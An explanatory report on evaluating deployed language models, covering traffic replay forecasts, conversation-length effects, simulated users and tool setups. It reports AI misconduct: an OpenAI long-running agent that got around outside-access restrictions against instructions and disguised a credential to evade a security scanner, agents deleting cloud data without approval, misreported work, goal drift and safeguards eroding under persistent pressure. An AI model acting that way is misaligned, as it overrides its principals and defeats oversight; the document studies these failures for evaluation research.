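The mix of prefixes and the rates of misbehaviour vary from week to week, even within one deployment. The researchers found that this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next for a typical category, but smaller for the categories that changed most between models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so users were not the only source of the variation. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts.

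### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

Forecasting a misbehaviour's rate requires a grader, and people can write graders only for misbehaviours they have thought of, so the audit is meant to find the others. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. The audit found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, and they conclude that the audit would have found it before the release.

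The prefixes came from GPT-5, which did not have this habit, so the old conversations contained no examples of it, only requests that led the new model to do it. Sampling therefore has an advantage over a curated set, whose writers have to imagine the failure first. But this is a single success, achieved in hindsight, with a fairly common misbehaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. For GPT-5.4 they audited the real conversations after release and found no new type of misbehaviour above the frequency they had set out to detect.

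### WildChat as a public substitute

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT traffic. To see whether outsiders could do something similar, the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of these conversations are very short, and in 3% the user only greets the model.

Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in this way, and the average error for each model was below a factor of 3. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is enough to detect a broad pattern, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

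Sheahan and Carroll analysed 19 categories and a larger set of models, including GPT-5 and the older o3, so their figures are not interchangeable with those in the paper. They found that 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the rate in deployment. If a misbehaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 responses, a prediction from WildChat could be as low as 2 or as high as 220. Rates across the categories span four orders of magnitude, so such predictions can still separate common failures from very rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the WildChat conversations were more than a year older than the model.

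Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's chain of thought, which the graders use to judge whether it meant to deceive. Both analyses therefore repeated the grading without it:

| Average error for misalignment categories | With chain of thought | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6× | 4.0× |

The average loss was modest, and it was not statistically significant in the three-model analysis. However, the loss varied by behaviour. In the five-model analysis, predictions became about three times worse for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as settled. To detect that behaviour, a grader has to compare what the model told the user with its private reasoning.

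The weakest predictions were in the six categories most relevant to agents. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold gap between them and the rest, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. But outliers don't fully explain the weakness, because these categories also did significantly worse on a score that allows for chance in rare events. A chat in which someone asks GPT-3.5 for a poem gives a new model few opportunities to misreport a long piece of work. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, because its users were talking to OpenAI's.

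### Use since the study

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used it to replay GPT-5.4 traffic, and reported the results in the GPT-5.5 system card. By July 2026, when OpenAI published the system card for the GPT-5.6 models, it had changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. Improving the pipeline is desirable, but a forecast is less useful if it can't be checked later. OpenAI could avoid this problem in future by keeping the old version of the pipeline and running it once more after release.

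For GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in the series that it simulated, OpenAI replayed the same traffic with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations. Previously, it had compared a simulated rate with a real one. If the simulated environment hides half of each model's failures, the ratio of their failure rates will still be correct. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that misreported work would fall by about 30%. It flagged changes at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so with ten categories and no real change, it could expect up to about one false alarm.

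The company now publishes the environment error alongside the forecasts. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. It judged that chance could explain most of the disallowed content errors, but that it could not explain several of the misalignment errors.

OpenAI also applies replay to its staff's coding agents, using another model to simulate the tools. Those simulations suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. This comparison is a useful check on the direction and rough size of a predicted change, although some of the replayed prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the prediction easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra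 System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. OpenAI cautions that such results are more informative about risk inside the company than about outside use.

All of these checks come from the company that owns the traffic. Others also simulate use before release, in different forms. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers. Its engineers can run 100 trajectories in under ten minutes, and they have caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. They use simulation to choose which versions to put through a live trial and measure the outcome in the trial itself, so their work does not test whether replay can forecast a rate.

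### What replay leaves out

The forecasts in the OpenAI study cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, chats with attachments, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and everything sent through the API or Codex. They also had no access to the conversations of people who had opted out of data sharing. People may well use Temporary Chats for their more sensitive questions, and if so, the sample underrepresents those questions. A rate from this traffic is no evidence about an agent that a company builds on the API.

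A larger replay can't include requests that only a new ability or product makes possible, because the archive contains none. A larger sample does help find failures that old prefixes can elicit, but rare failures require very large samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and a single case is too little to estimate a rate reliably. The researchers suggest sampling risky contexts more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. They also think tests aimed directly at severe failures are needed alongside replay.

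Finally, replay tests a single response from the candidate, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. Consider a hypothetical model that fails 1% of the time when its own previous reply was good but 60% of the time when it was bad, perhaps because it defends a false claim once it has made it. In long conversations, its failure rate would settle at about 2.4%. If the old model hardly ever failed, replay would estimate the rate at about 1%.

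This effect seems to have been limited for the 20 categories in the study. The prefixes from GPT-5.4's own deployment contained its earlier replies, and using GPT-5.2's prefixes instead changed the rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

But the graders in these experiments looked for failures that show in one response, and some failures become apparent only over several turns. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), judge models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but left unclear how much to delete. The model's code deleted entire rows, and the mistake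 became apparent only when the user ran it and reported that the data was gone. In another, the model ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, over eight consecutive turns, until the user told it to stop. Any one of those messages would have looked harmless to a grader.

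## Choosing conversation lengths and task lengths

Some failures build up over many replies, so evaluators also have to decide how long their test conversations and agent tasks should be. They need a way to measure length, and the common measures often give conflicting results.

### Measures of length

Evaluators can measure length in turns, tokens in the context, tool calls or elapsed time. They can also use the time a skilled person would need for the same work, as METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI agents, does in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

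Consider two hypothetical agent tasks:

| Measure | Booking a conference trip | Finding a bug in a payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 15 | 1 |
| Elapsed time | 2 days | 90 minutes |
| Tokens in context at the end | 25,000 | 300,000 |
| Tool calls | 20 | 220 |
| Working time for a skilled person | 40 minutes | 12 hours |

The trip task takes more turns and more elapsed time, because the user answers the agent's questions between meetings, but the bug task is longer by the other three measures.

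The best measure of length depends on the failure that evaluators suspect. Turns are useful if they think a user can wear down a refusal, while tokens are more relevant if they think the model stops following its system prompt as the context grows. The number of tool calls roughly measures an agent's opportunities to do damage, and elapsed time matters most when nobody is watching the agent. The time a person needs to complete a task indicates its difficulty, but METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

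METR also doesn't count a batch of separate jobs as one long task. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. That rule makes sense for measuring ability, but alignment evaluators may want to depart from it. An agent that works through all the problems in one session has a very full context by the 600th and might start inventing answers. The session is short by METR's measure but long in tokens, so evaluators should record several measures of length even if they select cases by only one.

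### How behaviour changes with length

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI gave no failure rates or conversation lengths, so evaluators can't derive a test length from it.

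OpenAI has since tested long conversations directly, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in them by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell whether a 50% improvement means a rise from 40% to 60%, for example, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also tested series of separate conversations, because a warning sign in one chat can change the meaning of a request in the next. A test of a single conversation, however long, can't detect whether a model misses that connection.

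In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured a decline under controlled conditions. They gave three openly available models a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. They count each message as a turn, so their 101-turn conversations contain 51 replies from the target model.

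| Share of replies labelled safe | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A test of the first reply alone would have made all three models look fairly safe. In every row, between two thirds and three quarters of the total fall had happened by the sixth reply, and the rest came over the next 45 replies. Evaluators who can test only a few lengths should therefore place several of them early and space the later ones widely.

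These results don't show that length alone causes the decline. Longer conversations also contained more pressure from the simulated user, and they continued after the model's first unsafe reply, so its concessions stayed in the context. Salmani and Lewis suspect that this accumulated history matters, because the target model's replies kept getting worse even when the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, though a message rated safe can still pursue a harmful aim. The study also used only two requests and one classifier, and no human checked the classifier's labels.

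Other experiments separate the effect of length from the effect of what happens during the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal them in pieces. For example, they split an arithmetic problem about making snowballs into five messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss.

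The drop appeared as soon as the instruction was spread over two messages. In a smaller experiment with two models, spreading it over eight made little further difference. These are mistakes rather than misalignment, and the models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that harm grows steadily with length. If the important change comes between one turn and two, adding 50-turn conversations to a test will not help locate it.

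Longer conversations can also improve behaviour. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or at the end of conversations of 6 to 21 turns. They filled the earlier turns with procedural confirmations, related topics, vague references or misleading suggestions. Most of the effects were neutral or beneficial, and Phi-4-mini became more accurate as conversations lengthened with all four kinds of content. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate as misleading turns accumulated, and less likely to answer that it did not know. Evaluators who tested long conversations with only one kind of content would have reached the wrong conclusion about at least one of these models.

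### OpenAI's long-running agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it.

In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. It was working on a public benchmark whose rules called for submissions on GitHub, and it followed those rules instead. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, a step on which earlier models had given up, and then published its work. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and stated that purpose in its reasoning.

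OpenAI's account suggests two ways a short test could miss such behaviour. A persistent model may break a rule only after many failed attempts, so a test that stopped the first case after half an hour would have recorded no breach. Steps that each look acceptable can also lead to an outcome nobody would approve, which a judge that reads one action at a time may miss even in a long test. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should reflect the distribution and length of real trajectories. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better.

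The incidents are weaker evidence about length than they may appear, because the model and the length of its tasks were both new. Earlier models had stopped trying, so longer tests of them might have found nothing. OpenAI published neither the lengths of the tests that missed the behaviour nor a failure rate during internal use. The incidents do show that some failures take time to develop, and that a time limit that suited the previous model can be too short for its successor.

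### Replayed, simulated and padded histories

To test a model at turn 40, evaluators need 39 earlier turns. They can replay a real history, simulate the whole interaction, or add filler to a short case.

Replay gives realistic requests and build-up, but long conversations are not a random sample of what users want. A conversation may have reached turn 40 because the old model kept misunderstanding the request. If the new model would have solved the problem at turn 3, replay tests the new model in a situation it would have prevented. Conversely, if the old model refused a request and the user left, the archive contains no long version of that conversation, although a more compliant model might have continued it.

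Williams and colleagues tried to reproduce the files and services behind agent histories, using roughly 120,000 trajectories of OpenAI employees working with Codex for which they had the full state of the code. They let the model simulating the tools consult the original trajectory, so that a repeated command could return its original result. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which becomes more likely the longer it continues. Even the same model may diverge. When OpenAI replayed some of its long-running agent's incidents, randomness and imperfect reconstruction meant that the agent might not repeat the misconduct.

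A full simulation lets the target model write its own side of the history, so the model reaches only situations it helped create. The bias comes from the simulated user. Salmani and Lewis's user never gave up, got bored or accepted a refusal, so their results for the 51st reply apply to a kind of conversation that few real users would have. Laban and Hayashi's user always supplied everything the model needed by the end and hardly ever wandered off the subject, so they think their estimates of the damage are too low. A small bias in each simulated message can also accumulate, and by turn 40 the conversation may not resemble any in actual use.

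Padding takes little effort and gives precise control over the number of tokens. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens to agent tasks, using random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell instead, from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its main text.

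It is hard to say whether these changes concern safety. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's performance fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that can't complete tasks will also do less harm, and the researchers think something other than safety training may have triggered some refusals. Performance also fell faster when the filler came after the task than when it came before.

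Padding with random tokens also leaves out most of what makes a long history dangerous, such as a frustrated user, failed attempts and earlier concessions by the model. A good result with padding is evidence that the model can find and follow an instruction in a large context, but it's poor evidence of how the model will behave after six hours of failing to get something to work.

### Histories written by another model

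Replay has a weakness when the old model behaved worse than the new one would have. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this weakness with agents that manage a fictional investment fund. The agents were assigned to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The researchers scored drift from 0, when all the money was in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, when all of it was in stocks that served the opposite goal.

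Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, while the newer models showed little or no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs and continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

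In a version where the agent had to switch goals partway, models generally drifted more after inheriting a 32-step first phase than a 16-step one. Some of this drift was in the portfolio they had inherited. Several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Evaluators who replay agent work should therefore check whether a bad score reflects the target model's own actions or an inherited state that it failed to repair.

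A model's own history can mislead it in the same way. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps and let the same model continue, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. So the danger doesn't depend on which model wrote the history, although another model may write one that the target never would. The takeover result is based on a single run that drifted. When the researchers tested a second environment, a hospital emergency room, they found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

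The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50% of cases when the first 30 turns already contain misbehaviour, and in 1% when they don't. If 60% of the replayed histories contain misbehaviour, the failure rate under replay is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 1% = 30.4%. If the target model would itself have misbehaved by that point in only 2% of conversations, its true rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2%. Replay would then overestimate the rate by a factor of about 15. In the earlier example, replay underestimated the rate because the old model was better behaved than the target model.

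Both conditional rates are still worth knowing. A user may continue an old chat after the company upgrades the model, or one agent may take over another's unfinished work, and the 50% rate is realistic in those cases. Evaluators should report separate rates for clean and contaminated histories, and run full simulations to estimate how often the target model contaminates its own history.

### A design with length bands

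Equal-width bands are an inefficient way to cover a wide range of lengths. Covering tasks of up to 10,000 tool calls takes 1,000 bands of 10 calls each, but only four if each band's upper limit is ten times the previous one. Chats cover a narrower range, so evaluators can use powers of two, with bands of 1 turn, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–63 and 64–127. This also puts more of the bands in the early turns, where Salmani and Lewis found the steepest decline.

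Every length band must also contain every task type. Suppose coding tasks fail 4% of the time and office tasks 1%, whatever their length. If the short band is 90% office work and the long band is 90% coding, their failure rates will be 1.3% and 3.7%. Length will appear to nearly triple the failure rate, though it has no effect. With equal numbers of each type in both bands, both rates would be 2.5%.

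A modest design for agents might look like this, where each number is a count of different tasks:

| Expected tool calls | Coding | Research | Office work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| 10–99 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| 100–999 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The longest band has a minimum of 60 tasks because, if the agent misbehaves in 5% of them, 60 tasks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The 20 tasks of a single type give only a 64% chance, so evaluators can draw conclusions about the longest band as a whole but hardly any about one type within it, such as long office work. If typical runs in the four bands take 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 calls, the longest band uses 75% of all tool calls despite having only 10% of the tasks. Formulas for allocating tests can improve on these numbers, but the minimum should stay, because without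 it evaluators will cut the longest band first when the budget shrinks.

Evaluators should assign tasks to length bands before the test, for example from human working times or from pilot runs with an earlier model, because the actual length depends partly on the target model's behaviour. If tasks were sorted by actual length, an agent that faked its results after 20 calls, in a task that takes 2,000 calls to do honestly, would count as a failure on a short task, and the long band would look safer than it is. Time and token limits also need to be generous enough for a persistent model to reach the behaviour in question.

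### The shortage of long tasks

Such a design needs long tasks, and even organisations that specialise in them have few. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number that would take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. As of May 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks ran to 16 hours or more, and METR had added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Johnston and colleagues estimate that by then about a quarter of individual Codex users had requested at least one 8-hour task.

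METR's suite measures ability, but an alignment test with few very long tasks would have a similar problem. If an agent misbehaved in 10% of tasks of 16 hours or more, a test with five such tasks would have a 59% chance of finding no misbehaviour. Running each task six times, as METR does, would give 30 runs but only five situations. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If misbehaviour varies between tasks in a similar way, repeated runs are a poor substitute for new tasks.

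METR's estimates show how uncertain results become when a suite has too few long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In a March staff note, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the suite. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Adding long tasks helps: with the January expansion, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

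In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The January count is therefore out of date, although the human times for the added tasks are again estimates.

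Alignment evaluators can build long tasks more easily than METR in one respect. METR has to know how long a person would take and whether the agent succeeded, but a test for misconduct can work even if the agent never finishes. It needs only a long stretch of realistic work and a judge who can recognise the misconduct. Developers can take such work from their own internal use of agents, and outsiders can write projects in which each step depends on the last.

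If a band still has too few tasks, evaluators should report it as nearly empty instead of merging it with the one below. As of May, an "8 hours or more" band in METR's suite would have contained 26 tasks under 16 hours and 5 longer ones, so a low failure rate in that band would have been weak evidence about work that takes a person several days.

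## User types, tool setups and the realism of simulated contexts

Test tasks of the same length can differ in who is asking and what the agent is allowed to do. Evaluators can rarely recruit real users for every test or give an untested model access to a real company's systems, so they simulate both. They must choose which users and tools to simulate, and check that the simulated ones behave enough like real ones for the results to apply to real use.

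### What a persona specifies

A simulated user plays a persona, which is a written description of a person. At least six features of that person can affect how the target model behaves:

| Feature | Label in the persona | Behaviour that should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic group | aged 67, from Nairobi | writes in Kenyan English, if dialect matters to the test |
| Goal | wants a refund | turns down store credit |
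| Expertise | new to programming | doesn't notice that the agent deleted a failing test |
| Emotional state | angry | sends short, accusing messages |
| Persistence | stubborn | asks again after three refusals |
| Intent | plans to commit fraud | hides the purpose and splits up the request |

A user's expertise, persistence and intent usually matter more to an alignment test than their age or nationality. A user who can't read code is less likely to notice when a model falsely claims to have finished a programming task, and testing whether a model will keep refusing a request requires a user who keeps asking.

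Telling a model to play a type of user doesn't guarantee that it will behave like one. PayPal's AI team, in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), found that flat descriptions such as "you are an angry customer" produce nearly identical conversations. The team instead gave each simulated customer a set of traits, an emotional state that reacts to events, and one of four levels of vagueness. Over 64,698 conversations, the agent's success rate varied by 15.8 percentage points across eight such profiles. The choice of profile therefore affected the agent's success rate, but differences between simulated customers can't show how much the rate would vary between real ones.

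Adding more biographical detail does not solve the problem. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal states as it played different personas. They started with age and gender, then added details such as education and decision style. In one large Qwen model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 to under 6, so the model represented the personas as more alike when their descriptions were more detailed.

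The models' answers had a weakness similar to the one in their internal states. Groups of people who disagreed strongly in surveys did not reliably disagree when models played them. When the researchers used personas to predict responses to marketing, personas that gave only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts.

*Back in Style* (2026) cites evidence that personas can also collapse back towards a default assistant voice during long conversations. It treats a persona as a way of speaking and relating to others rather than membership of a demographic group. Attempts to force distinctive roles, however, can produce caricatures, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes.

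Evaluators should define user types by behaviour they can check in the transcript. If 100 test conversations carry the label "persistent" but the user asks again after a refusal in only 30 of them, the test contains 30 persistent users. Evaluators should also check late turns separately, because a user who starts out stubborn may be apologising by turn 20.

### Comparisons with real users

Some of the best evidence on simulated users comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customer instead, and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

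The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose models made it look better than that when they played the customer, with success rates of up to 77.8%. The messages suggest why:

| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

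Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might only mention a return. The agent then had less to find out and fewer chances to make mistakes. The human participants were also playing roles, with no money of their own at stake, so 63.6% is not the success rate a real airline would see.

These differences are hard to remove with a better prompt. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to rewrite GPT-5-mini's persona. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the model's overall score for similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

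Another approach is to train a model on the human side of real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review of simulated environments, describes work in which assistants scored substantially lower with such user models, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But lower scores don't prove that a simulator is realistic. Agents also did worse with the four specialised simulators in the τ-bench comparison than with people, and the researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. One of these simulators, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

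An average can also hide errors that cancel out. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five simulated runs. Simulated success therefore averaged 50%, and American participants averaged a similar 45.2%. But these participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where simulated users never did, and only 39.0% of the time on the tasks where simulated users had a 60% success rate.

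Part of this pattern comes from the design. On tasks where simulated users had failed all five runs, people could not do worse, and another five simulated runs might also have produced some successes. The design is less likely to explain the fall from 60% to 39%, although this level contained only three tasks.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The simulation's error, averaged over the difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

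The model that plays the user also affects the results. Across all 115 shop tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Evaluators should therefore name the model they used to play the user and repeat at least part of the test with another one.

These studies measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they misbehaved. Unrealistic simulated users could make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is. A polite customer who gives all the information at once puts little pressure on the agent, so the test may miss misconduct that begins after several failed attempts. The user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, who never accepted a refusal, probably makes models look worse than they would with most people.

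### Checking the simulated users

Evaluators who can't run every test with people need a way to tell good simulated users from bad ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three published sets of checks by sabotaging simulated users in ten ways, such as changing a user's goal, removing its requirements, making it stop early, or telling it to approve broken work. The three sets detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected when the user favoured one agent over others, and their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work.

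The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but they designed the checks in response to these gaps and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably. The checks were much worse at telling whether an individual conversation was sound. For faults that changed things such as a user's goal or persona, a threshold that let through 5% of the sabotaged conversations rejected 90% of the sound simulated ones.

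Comparing averages can make one of the faults look like an improvement. The ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than real users did, so ending their conversations early made them look more realistic as a group, even though they were stopping before they had properly inspected the agent's work. Simulated users can match real users on average length while many of them pursue the wrong goal or ignore a requirement, so evaluators need to compare some simulated conversations with those of the particular people being simulated.

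A simulated user who approves broken work is an especially serious fault in an alignment test. If the agent claims to have finished a job and the simulated user thanks it and leaves, the test ends before the turn where a real user would ask why the program crashes and the agent would have to admit the problem or lie about it.

### Personas in proportion and personas for breadth

Evaluators also have to choose a set of personas, which can either match the frequencies of user types in deployment or cover as wide a range as possible. A random sample of 100 users would probably miss a type that makes up one user in 1,000, such as people who are both hostile and persistent, but evaluators aiming for breadth would include that type deliberately.

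At Google DeepMind, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, developed a method for building broad sets:

1. A language model turns a short description, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", into a questionnaire about two or three traits or preferences.
2. A program called a persona generator decides where each of 25 people falls on those dimensions, then writes a full description of each person.
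3. A language model answers the questionnaire as each persona. Six measures score how widely the answers spread, including how much of the possible range they cover and how large the biggest gap is.
4. Another model rewrites the generator's code, and the search keeps the versions that score best. The researchers repeated this for 500 rounds.

They then compared 100 of the resulting personas with 1,000 people's answers to a standard personality questionnaire that the search had not used. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, and 98% fell within it. A set drawn from Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US population statistics, covered 51.5%. The first set also matched the frequencies of human answers more closely, because the Nemotron personas had clustered around agreeable, stereotypical responses.

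The best-scoring generator wrote short first-person accounts of how someone reasons in different situations. This may help reconcile the result with the finding that longer biographies make personas more alike, since an account of how a person reacts guides the model more than a list of facts about them does.

The new personas also showed some signs of behaving differently. When the researchers simulated the aftermath of a car crash, ordinary personas stayed polite and cooperative even towards a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car, while the new ones expressed frustration. But the comparison was mostly qualitative, and nobody has shown that the variety lasts through a 40-turn conversation.

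Paglieri and colleagues point out that evaluators can later resample a broad set of user types to match any target population. This requires knowing how common each type is in that population, and usage statistics seldom record traits such as persistence.

A cheaper option is to take part of each conversation from a real person. In one design from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the first message comes from WildChat and a language model writes the rest, following a randomly chosen guideline for user behaviour. This makes the requests realistic, but the designers still invented the mix of behaviours, since each guideline is equally likely to be chosen.

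### Specifying the tools

An agent can only misuse what it has access to, so a test's description should include the tool setup. Evaluators should record which tools the agent has and which actions need a person's approval. For each tool, they should also record whether it can write or only read, whether anyone can undo its actions, whether its responses are live or simulated, and how it fails.

Testers should also keep the exact wording of each tool's name and description, because the agent reads both. Bousetouane, whose company makes a tool for testing agents, recommends in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) that a description cover the tool's purpose, inputs, side effects and error handling. He also lists minimal permissions and confirmation before an action among the usual protections. A test that includes these protections is weak evidence of how the agent will behave for a customer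 who leaves them out.

Tool names alone can have a large effect on how agents behave. In *PropensityBench* (2025), Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one for the same task, and explicitly warned them against the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name made the harm obvious. This rose to 59.3% when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode" instead of one that mentioned forced privilege escalation, although the description and warnings had not changed.

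Real tools usually work, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use. The experiment shows that evaluators who invent alarming names for their tools may measure how the model reacts to the names. They should copy names and descriptions from real products where they can.

Permissions determine which failures are possible at all. Suppose a subscription company asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records and report how many it merged. The system prompt forbids it to delete any record with an unpaid invoice. The request, the tools and the data stay the same in every test, and only the agent's permission on the database changes:

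| Permission on the database | Misbehaviour this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Read only | reporting merges that never happened, or using someone else's password to gain write access |
| Write, if a person approves each deletion | misdescribing a forbidden deletion so that the person approves it |
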